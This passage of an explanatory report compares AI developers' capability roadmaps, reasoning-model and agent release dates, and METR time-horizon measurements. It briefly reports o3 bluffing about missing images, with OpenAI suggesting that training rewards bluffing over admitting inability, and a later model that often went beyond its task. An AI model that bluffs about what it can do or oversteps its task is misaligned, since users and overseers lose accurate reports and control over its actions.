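- "Self-iteration", in which AI surpasses people by learning directly from data about the physical world and by improving its own training and design.

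Wu gave no years for the stages. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), the industry was then roughly at the second stage. He did give dates for Alibaba's infrastructure plans. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on infrastructure, and a tenfold increase in the energy use of Alibaba's data centres between 2022 and 2032.

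Six weeks later, at another conference, Wu renamed the three stages intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). He said that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was now a present reality. In September he had described AGI as inevitable, which suggests that it was still to come. Neither account mentions a test that AI systems had passed in between, so AGI apparently moved from the future to the present because Wu had renamed a stage.

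Wu also had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence. Introducing Afra's column, ChinaTalk's editor noted that Alibaba's share price had jumped, and thought its cloud growth and spending plans explained the new tone better than a change of belief did.

### The plans side by side

None of the developers named an outside judge to decide whether a stage had been reached. In the table, "not stated" means that the plan did not specify who would decide.

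| Plan | Stages and what they mean | Dates | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, November 2023 | Emerging, competent, expert, exceptional and superhuman, by comparison with skilled adults; autonomy has a separate scale | None | Not settled; the laboratory controls the scale |
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Chatbots: conversation. Reasoners: doctorate-level problems without tools. Agents: several days of acting for a user. Innovators: new innovations. Organizations: an organisation's work | None | OpenAI's leaders placed the company on the scale themselves |
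| Anthropic, February 2025 | Assists: helps with current work. Collaborates: hours of independent work. Pioneers: breakthroughs that would take teams years | 2024, 2025 and 2027 | Not stated |
| Altman, June 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work; systems that find novel insights; robots that do real-world tasks | 2025, 2026 ("likely") and 2027 ("may") | Not stated |
| Alibaba, September 2025 | Emergence of intelligence: learns from people. Autonomous action: uses tools and writes software. Self-iteration: improves itself and surpasses people | None | Not stated |

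If each target is taken to fall in December of its named year, Anthropic's plan allowed 10 months for its second stage and 34 months for its third. On the same basis, Altman's essay allowed 18 months for novel insights and 30 months for robots.

### Whether reasoning had to come before agents

Reasoning should help agents because one early mistake can spoil everything an agent does after it. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about 36 per cent of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 82 per cent. This calculation is too simple because real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, but a model that checks its work should benefit from that too. This is probably what Altman meant when he said that level 2 enables level 3.

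Some companies developed agents before or separately from reasoning models. Anthropic released a public test version of "computer use", which lets Claude operate ordinary software, on 22 October 2024. It released its first reasoning model four months later, on the same day as the preview of Claude Code. When Altman spoke about o1 in September 2024, Axios described the agents that Salesforce and other companies were building as a separate path from OpenAI's work on reasoning. OpenAI followed its own order, releasing o1 before its main agent products.

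Whether the order was right depends on how level 3 is defined. If an agent is any system that can take actions, agents and reasoning models arrived at about the same time, and some agents came first. If an agent must be able to work for several days, the order has held so far, since the models that later managed tasks of many hours were all reasoning models. But this is weak evidence that reasoning was necessary, because by then the leading developers were training nearly all their best models to reason, which left no comparable models without reasoning to test against.

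The other plans don't treat reasoning as its own stage. Wu put it in the first stage with conversation. Anthropic left it out of its chart and argued in the same announcement that reasoning should be part of a general model, not a separate product. When the interviewer at the Sequoia event asked Altman whether AI would move from assistants to agents to complete applications, he agreed but said it would feel "very continuous".

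The case for putting agents before innovators is even weaker. AlphaFold advanced biology before ChatGPT existed, and it didn't need to act on its own for days to do so. It would meet the short definition of level 4, "AI that can aid in invention", without passing through levels 1, 2 or 3. Morris and colleagues use the opposite order, giving protein folding as an example of AI in the role of an expert, one step below an agent.

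Organisations such as grocery shops and taxi companies can run for years without inventing anything or employing anyone with a doctorate. OpenAI's levels therefore look more like different kinds of work, each of which can be easy or hard, than like successive stages.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can choose how independently an agent operates, regardless of its capabilities. A company could therefore claim to have reached the agent stage by giving an existing model more tools and having it ask the user for approval less often. Those changes would meet the short definition of level 3, but allowing a model to work for several days does not mean it can do so well.

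### Whether the upper levels are beyond human level

Bloomberg's headline described OpenAI's scale as progress toward "human-level" problem solving. The upper levels arguably go beyond human ability, since no individual can do the work of a large company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for minds that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields, including systems that do so by combining many lesser intelligences. Level 5 could easily fit that description. Even level 2 might count as a superintelligence of speed if the system solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate but thousands of times faster.

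One reply is that the levels may only require AI to match people, or groups of people, since ordinary employees come up with innovations and most organisations are small. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) adds that a level 5 system could still be a tool, with no lasting identity of its own. Bloomberg also reported that the scale was meant to track progress toward software "capable of outperforming humans", so OpenAI had not said it would stop at human level.

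The reply supports the label but weakens the case for the order of the levels. OpenAI's published definitions fit two readings of level 5. If running a corner shop is enough, a system might reach level 5 before it could invent anything or solve doctorate-level problems. If level 5 means running a large research company, it plausibly does come last, but it is then well beyond human level.

Google DeepMind's scale avoids this problem because it compares systems with people at every level and keeps "superhuman" for the top one. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's older definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", at level 4. That level requires a system to be in the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on most tasks, but not to beat everyone.

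## Reasoning models: promised dates and releases, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI never gave a date for reaching "reasoners", the second of its five levels, but it did say when it would release several of the models meant to reach that level. It released most of them within a few weeks of the dates it gave. It was less reliable about which products it would release, dropping its o3 model from the plan in February 2025 and restoring it in April.

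### How a reasoning model is made

A developer starts with a base model, an ordinary language model trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but little practice at working through problems.

The practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For chatbots, the reward usually came from human preferences. People compared answers, and developers trained a second model to imitate their judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reasoning tasks allow a more direct reward, because a computer can check the outcome. It can compare an answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see if it passes its tests. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training cycle:

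1. The training software gives the model a question.
2. The model writes several solutions.
3. A checking program awards each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The software adjusts the model to make solutions like the correct ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a version of this method that compares each solution with the others for the same question. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and gets two right. The average reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The software scales these differences to set how strongly it encourages or discourages each solution. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only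 some of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that rewards for final answers are enough to train models in mathematics and programming, without telling them which steps to take, and that models start to check and correct their own work without explicit training in it. DeepSeek tried this on a base model that had seen no specially prepared examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its chains of thought grew longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added readable worked examples before the reinforcement learning.

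Extra computation also helps while the model is answering. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent, and using a scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent.

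OpenAI found the same effect in programming. It trained a version of o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could submit up to 50 solutions per problem. The model scored 213 points under that limit and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

The method works less well where no program can check the answer, which *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability". OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it asked people to compare unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

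### Why reasoning models improved so quickly

Before 2024, developers mostly expected progress to come from larger pre-training runs. Their "scaling laws", which are statistical patterns in earlier results, suggested that models would improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. By November 2024, many people doubted that models were still improving this way, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024). *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) mentions press reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's next large model was behind schedule and over budget.

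With reasoning models, developers could use their computing power to put an existing base model through more reinforcement learning, without waiting for a larger pre-training run. They could also use it to let the finished model think for longer. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 only 99 days after releasing o1-preview. OpenAI (2025) later wrote that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. The smaller o3-mini came out eight weeks after the full version of o1, and OpenAI (2025) reported that at its medium setting it matched o1 in mathematics, programming and science.

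This speed was probably due in part to reasoning training starting small. A company with large data centres can easily make a modest training run ten times bigger. But after a few such increases, reasoning training uses as much compute as the largest pre-training runs, and further growth has to wait for new data centres. Pre-training also remained important, since every reasoning model begins with a base model. The jump from o1 to o3 would therefore have been a poor basis for a long-range timetable, as the earlier scaling laws had been.

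### From o1-preview to o3-mini

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It described o1-preview as an early model without web browsing or file uploads, and said GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term. It promised regular updates but did not say when it would release the full o1.

Altman was slightly more specific the following week. Axios reported him saying that users would see the model get much better "in the coming months" as OpenAI moved from o1-preview to o1. The full model came out on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024). OpenAI was three months early if Altman meant six months, but he could reasonably have had December in mind.

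On 20 December 2024, OpenAI showed test results for o3 and o3-mini. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) recorded Altman's plan to release o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 "shortly after that". Until then, only safety researchers could apply to use the models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* explained that more capable models needed new kinds of tests and that outside researchers might notice risks the company had missed.

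OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, as promised. DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier and its app had topped the download charts, which prompted Altman to say that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He had announced the o3-mini date a month before R1 came out, so that date is not evidence that OpenAI released anything earlier than planned.

In January Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said the full o3 was on track for "February-March", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Cancels Its o3 AI Model*.

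### The plan of February 2025 and its reversal

On 12 February Altman cancelled the separate release of o3. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that OpenAI would next release GPT-4.5, its last model without a chain of thought. The company would then combine its reasoning and GPT models in GPT-5, "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3". Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, he replied "weeks / months".

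Altman's reason was that the product range had become too complicated, and he said OpenAI hated having a menu of models as much as its customers did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, saw "a major retreat" and argued that more data and computing power had not even produced GPT-5. Marcus had a point about pre-training, since OpenAI was giving up on models that relied on it alone. But his criticism was weak evidence of an overall slowdown, because o3 had just done far better than o1 on several difficult tests.

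GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February as a "research preview", initially for subscribers paying $200 a month and for developers. It never left preview.

On 4 April Altman reversed the decision about o3. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes him as saying that o3 and another reasoning model, o4-mini, would come out "probably in a couple of weeks" and GPT-5 "in a few months". His reasons were that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had thought, had found it harder than expected to "smoothly integrate everything", and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

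Difficulty with integration is a believable reason for the change, since the February plan depended on combining models that OpenAI had built separately. The promise of a better GPT-5 is harder to assess, because a company can claim that almost any delay will improve the product.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, two days before the two weeks were up. Both models could search the web, run code and analyse images as part of their reasoning. OpenAI promised a slower, more reliable version called o3-pro "in a few weeks", but did not release it until 10 June, almost eight weeks later.

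OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released to customers was a different model from the one it had demonstrated. In December, o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test how well a system learns new rules, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tested the released model in April and measured 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium. The released model used much less computation per puzzle. Shortly before the release, Altman had said that o3 had improved significantly since the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*. That may have been true in ordinary use, but the December scores were still a poor guide to what customers would receive.

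### What GPT-5 delivered

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Free ChatGPT users had been able to select a reasoning model since o3-mini came out in January, but GPT-5 gave them reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it. The release differed from the February plan in several ways.

Altman had promised free users unlimited access to GPT-5, as Nolan reported. But free users had usage limits, after which they would get a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). GPT-5 also contained a successor to o3 rather than o3 itself. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* lists "gpt-5-thinking" as the replacement for o3 and "gpt-5-main" for GPT-4o.

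The reasoning and non-reasoning models were still separate, and a program called a router chose between them according to the question. OpenAI planned to merge them into one model "in the near future". This arrangement fit the February post, which had promised a "system". But paying customers could still select the reasoning model from a menu, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router malfunctioned at launch. For some users, the product did not at first "just work" as Altman had wanted.

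### Reasoning models from other developers

In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI would release its Grok 3 model at the end of the year. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, about two months late. The launch included a test version of a reasoning mode, which Musk had not mentioned in July.

DeepSeek offered an early version of R1 through its website in November 2024. It said that a version anyone could download would follow, but gave no date, then released the full model on 20 January 2025. The release showed that OpenAI had only a short lead, because R1 came out less than seven weeks after the full o1 and scored about as well on several mathematics and programming tests.

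In February 2025, press reports citing people familiar with DeepSeek said that the company had planned to release its next model, R2, in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek did not confirm this. It released an improved R1 in May and added a reasoning mode to its general model, V3.1, in August, but it had not released a model called R2 by the end of 2025. Other reports attributed the delay to difficulties with training on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek may well have missed an internal target, but it had not publicly committed to a date.

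On 5 April 2025, Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, neither of which was a reasoning model, and said that a version called Llama 4 Reasoning was on the way. It gave no release date, and the model never came out.

Google and Anthropic released their first reasoning models without promising dates beforehand. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as an experimental model on 19 December 2024, the day before OpenAI demonstrated o3. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, eleven days after the press reported that such a model was coming within weeks. Without promised dates, neither release can count as late, and neither is evidence that Google or Anthropic plans better than OpenAI.

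### The promises compared

As before, unnumbered "weeks" count as four weeks and unnumbered "months" as six, while "a few" means three.

| Statement | Date made | Promised date | Actual date | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Grok 3 at the end of the year | July 2024 | December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 2 months | 0.4 |
| Altman: move from o1-preview to o1 "in the coming months" | September 2024 | March 2025 | 5 December 2024 | −3 months | −0.5 |
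| Altman: o3-mini "around the end of January" | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Altman: o3 "shortly after that" | 20 December 2024 | No date | 16 April 2025 | None | None |
| Weil: o3 in "February-March" | January 2025 | March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 1 month | 0.5 |
| Altman: GPT-4.5 in "weeks" | 12 February 2025 | 12 March 2025 | 27 February 2025, preview only | −13 days to preview | −0.5 to preview |
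| Altman: GPT-5 in "months" | 12 February 2025 | August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Altman: no separate release of o3 | 12 February 2025 | No date | Reversed on 4 April 2025 | None | None |
| Press reports, not DeepSeek: R2 in early May | February 2025 | May 2025 | Not released by the end of 2025 | Not a company promise | None |
| Altman: o3 and o4-mini in "a couple of weeks" | 4 April 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | −2 days | −0.1 |
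| Altman: GPT-5 in "a few months" | 4 April 2025 | July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 1 month | 0.3 |
| Meta: Llama 4 Reasoning on the way | April 2025 | No date | Never released | None | None |
| OpenAI: o3-pro in "a few weeks" | 16 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | 10 June 2025 | 34 days | 1.6 |

OpenAI made seven dated promises that ended in a full release, and it was late on three of them, by about five weeks at most. This is a good record, but all seven promises were for releases within six months. When a release is that close, a company has often already trained some version of the model, and most of the remaining work is testing, integration and finding enough computing capacity. Meeting such short-range dates is weak evidence that the same company can predict what it will be able to build in three years.

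The GPT-5 result also depends heavily on how "months" is read. If Altman's February reply meant three months, GPT-5 was three months late and the slip ratio was 1 instead of 0. Readers at the time could not have known how many months he meant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months, GPT-4.5 within weeks* (2025) repeated the vague wording in its headline.

The table shows no slip for o3 because neither its cancellation nor the reversal missed a date, but the cancellation was probably the biggest planning failure of the period. A software company expecting o3 in March would have learned in February that the model would never be released separately, and then in April that it would be out within two weeks, which made the roadmap hard to use.

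### Whether OpenAI reached level 2

To reach Level 2, a system must solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. The best early evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates, who answered about 70 per cent correctly. With one attempt per question, o1-preview scored 73.3 per cent and o1 scored 77.3 per cent.

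By that comparison, OpenAI reached level 2 in September 2024, two months after it described the levels. But o1's average combines very different scores of 92.8 per cent in physics, 69.2 in biology and 64.7 in chemistry. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable in every respect than someone with a doctorate.

Later models scored well above the human average. o3 scored 87.7 per cent in December 2024, and GPT-5 pro, the version of GPT-5 that thinks longest, scored 88.4 per cent in August 2025. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* lists a best score of 97 per cent in 2026. It ranks o1-preview 151st of 247 models, though the model was second of 71 when it was released.

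It is more doubtful whether o3 could handle "basic" tasks. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called it very impressive in December 2024 but said that it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. A scientist with a doctorate would notice that the images were missing. OpenAI suggested that training can cause this behaviour, because a model may earn more reward by bluffing than by admitting that it cannot do a task.

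FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with around 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, later measured about 10 per cent for the released o3. The two results came from different versions of the model, different amounts of computation and different sets of problems, so they don't show that OpenAI had misreported its score. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, but this was not widely known until after the o3 demonstration.

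In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 97.6 per cent. The two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch AI had found errors in the benchmark and cut Tier 4 to 43 corrected problems, but corrections on that scale cannot explain most of the rise.

Tier 4 is far harder than the basic problem-solving in OpenAI's definition of level 2, so the score of 5 per cent did not mean that models still fell short of that level in 2025. The 2026 score shows that models have reached it for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The score is much weaker evidence about problems where people disagree about what counts as a good answer, or where the hard part is noticing that the question makes no sense.

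If level 2 means answering short science questions as well as people with doctorates do, the most defensible date for reaching it is therefore September 2024. OpenAI's shorter definition, "human-level problem-solving", can't be dated this way because OpenAI did not say which problems a system had to solve or how often it could fail.

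## Agents: promised dates and releases, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their first agents between October 2024 and July 2025, around when OpenAI's executives had said agents would arrive. The three companies usually announced a product on the day it came out, so there are few promised dates to check. Apple and Amazon announced new versions of their voice assistants, Siri and Alexa, long before they could make them work reliably, and most of their customers waited more than two years for them.

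### How an agent works

An agent is a language model plus a program, called a scaffold, that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel a gym membership on the gym's website.

1. The scaffold gives the model the request and an observation, such as a screenshot of the gym's home page.
2. The model chooses an action and writes it as a command, such as a click on "My account".
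3. The scaffold carries out the command with the right tool, here a web browser.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a screenshot of the account page, to the record that the model reads.
5. The model chooses its next action from the longer record. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished, asks the user for help or reaches a limit on time or computation.

A programming agent goes through the same loop with different tools. It reads files, edits them, runs the program and reads any error messages.

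At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, a voice assistant phoned a strawberry seller, played by the OpenAI engineer who had built the demonstration. It asked about flavours and prices, then ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries for about $1,416. In the podcast *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), the engineer said he hadn't needed to write a loop himself, because each tool call automatically triggered the model's next step. The demonstration showed that the loop worked, but not how the assistant would cope with a seller who didn't know what it was going to ask.

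### Why long tasks fail

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 82 per cent of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰) and about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

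Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it can make an agent useful for a day's work.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that every mistake is permanent. If an agent still makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, attributes the growing length of tasks that models can handle mainly to their greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

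An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it in time to reverse it. A failed software test often points to the faulty line, but a wrong click on a website may open a page that looks reasonable. An agent can restore an old version of a file, but it can't take back an email. Developers therefore often make agents ask permission before important actions. For example, Amazon's new Alexa can ask the user to confirm an order before placing it, according to Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access*.

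Steps can also fail together. If an agent misunderstands the request at the start, it may carry out every later step correctly and still produce something the user didn't want. This was still a problem in late 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted and often went beyond its task.

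### What the companies said about timing

Altman said in September 2024 that level 2 would enable level 3 "relatively quickly", but he gave no date. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* said it was unclear whether the new reasoning models would become the agents or agents would need another change of method. Reasoning models did become agents. OpenAI built its research agent, deep research, on a version of o3 and its programming agent, Codex, on another.

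In October 2024 Weil, OpenAI's product chief, told the Financial Times that agents would reach the mainstream in 2025. He was right that developers would release many agents that year, but he didn't say how many people would have to use them, or how often, for agents to count as mainstream. In January 2025 Altman added that agents might join the workforce that year, a prediction about their effect on work rather than their release.

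Google announced Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024 as a model for the "agentic era". On the same day it gave selected testers two experimental agents: Project Mariner, which operates a web browser, and Jules, which fixes software. Google gave no date for a wider release of Mariner but said it would offer Jules to other interested developers in early 2025.

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to release Operator, its first agent for general use, in January as a research preview. OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025. This suggests that OpenAI had a realistic internal schedule two months ahead, but the company had not publicly promised a January release.

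### Previews and general availability

A product counts as generally available in the table once the developer removes the preview label or, if it never had one, once all paying subscribers can get it.

| Agent | What it does | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer use | Operates a computer from screenshots | 22 October 2024 | Still a test version at the end of 2025 |
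| Google's Project Mariner | Operates a web browser | December 2024 for testers, May 2025 for some American subscribers | None by the end of 2025 |
| Google's Jules | Fixes and writes software | December 2024 for testers, May 2025 for the public | August 2025 |
| OpenAI's Operator | Operates a web browser | 23 January 2025 | None; closed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's deep research | Searches the web and writes a report | 2 February 2025, for subscribers paying $200 a month | 25 February 2025 |
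| Claude Code | Writes and tests software | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| OpenAI's Codex | Writes and tests software | 16 May 2025 | 6 October 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Browses, researches and produces files | None | July 2025 |

All three programming agents became generally available within eight months of their first preview. None of the three agents that began by operating a browser or a whole computer became generally available under its own name in 2025. OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser control with the abilities of the deep research tool.

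The difference is consistent with how easily each kind of agent can repair its mistakes. Programmers already use automatic tests and keep old versions of their files, so a programming agent can check and undo much of its work. A browser agent has to use websites designed for people, and often gets no clear signal when something has gone wrong. Developers also had a commercial reason to finish programming agents first, since software companies would pay for them.

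### Siri and Alexa+

On 10 June 2024 Apple announced a more personal version of Siri that would use information in the user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. Apple said some of the features it announced that day would arrive "over the course of the next year", so they were due by June 2025.

On 7 March 2025 Apple postponed the new Siri. Bloomberg reported that month that a senior manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. Enthusiasts might tolerate that failure rate in an experimental agent they pay for, but someone who asks a phone when to collect a relative from the airport needs the right answer. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June that the work needed more time to meet the company's quality standard.

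Apple released the new Siri with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Digital Trends' *Siri AI is finally here with iOS 27* reports that it had the three abilities Apple described in 2024. But IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* describes the release as a beta, or test version, initially in English only. Users had to switch it on, and some had to join a waiting list. Apple built it with Google, using Gemini technology.

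The release was a preview, and it came 15 months after Apple's original due date. When Apple announced the delay, it said the features would arrive "in the coming year", and it later said this meant 2026. The preview was three months early by that second promise.

Amazon announced a new Alexa based on a language model in September 2023. It said American customers would be able to try an early version but did not give a date. In February 2025 it introduced the product again as Alexa+, with early access starting the next month. The first customers received it on 31 March 2025, 18 months after the original announcement. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026, 29 months after the original announcement.

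Renaming the product made the delay harder to see. Business Standard, for example, dates the first announcement of Alexa+ to 2025, which is correct for the name but leaves out the first 17 months of waiting.

By October 2026, Alexa+ was free for all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Its international release was still under way. Amazon opened it to everyone in Canada in June (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). India got early access in September and Japan on 29 October (Keitai Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始*).

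Apple and Amazon probably faced a harder task than companies launching new agents. People already relied on Siri and Alexa for alarms, calls and lights, so the new versions had to add abilities without getting worse at existing tasks. This difficulty helps explain the delays, but both companies knew about it when they made their announcements.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon for a model is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

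METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

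Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares the agents with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, because an employee who already knows the software might need much less time.

The table gives METR's estimates for leading models. For 2025, the 50% figures come from the update METR (2026) published in January, and the 80% figures come from an older set of tasks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

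| Model and release | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Not listed |
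| Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range | About 4 hours |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post on METR's results, gives the 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5, and Naam gives the figure for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its calculations, so the January figures aren't exactly comparable with the later ones.

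On the older tasks, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Agents could complete much longer tasks some of the time, but not reliably. The 80% horizon then rose sharply in early 2026, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run.

The gap between the horizons is also evidence that the kind of task matters as well as its length. The simple calculation of compounding errors assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, which would make its 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon. On the older tasks, the ratio was about a fifth for GPT-5 and less than a tenth for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third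 and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

The longest estimates are much less certain. In January 2026 only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the best models had nearly exhausted the test. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The test therefore can't rank two models that both score "at least 16 hours".

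A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are contrived. Witkin argues this in *Against the METR graph*, and adds that METR compared the models with too small and unrepresentative a group of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, since a program can score the answer and the agent doesn't have to deal with other people. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified technical tasks, but 16 hours on METR's scale is not the same as two days of ordinary office work.

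On 20 November 2026, METR released new tests that include longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models' judgement about what was worth testing was not yet as good as their coding.

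### Computer use and freelance work

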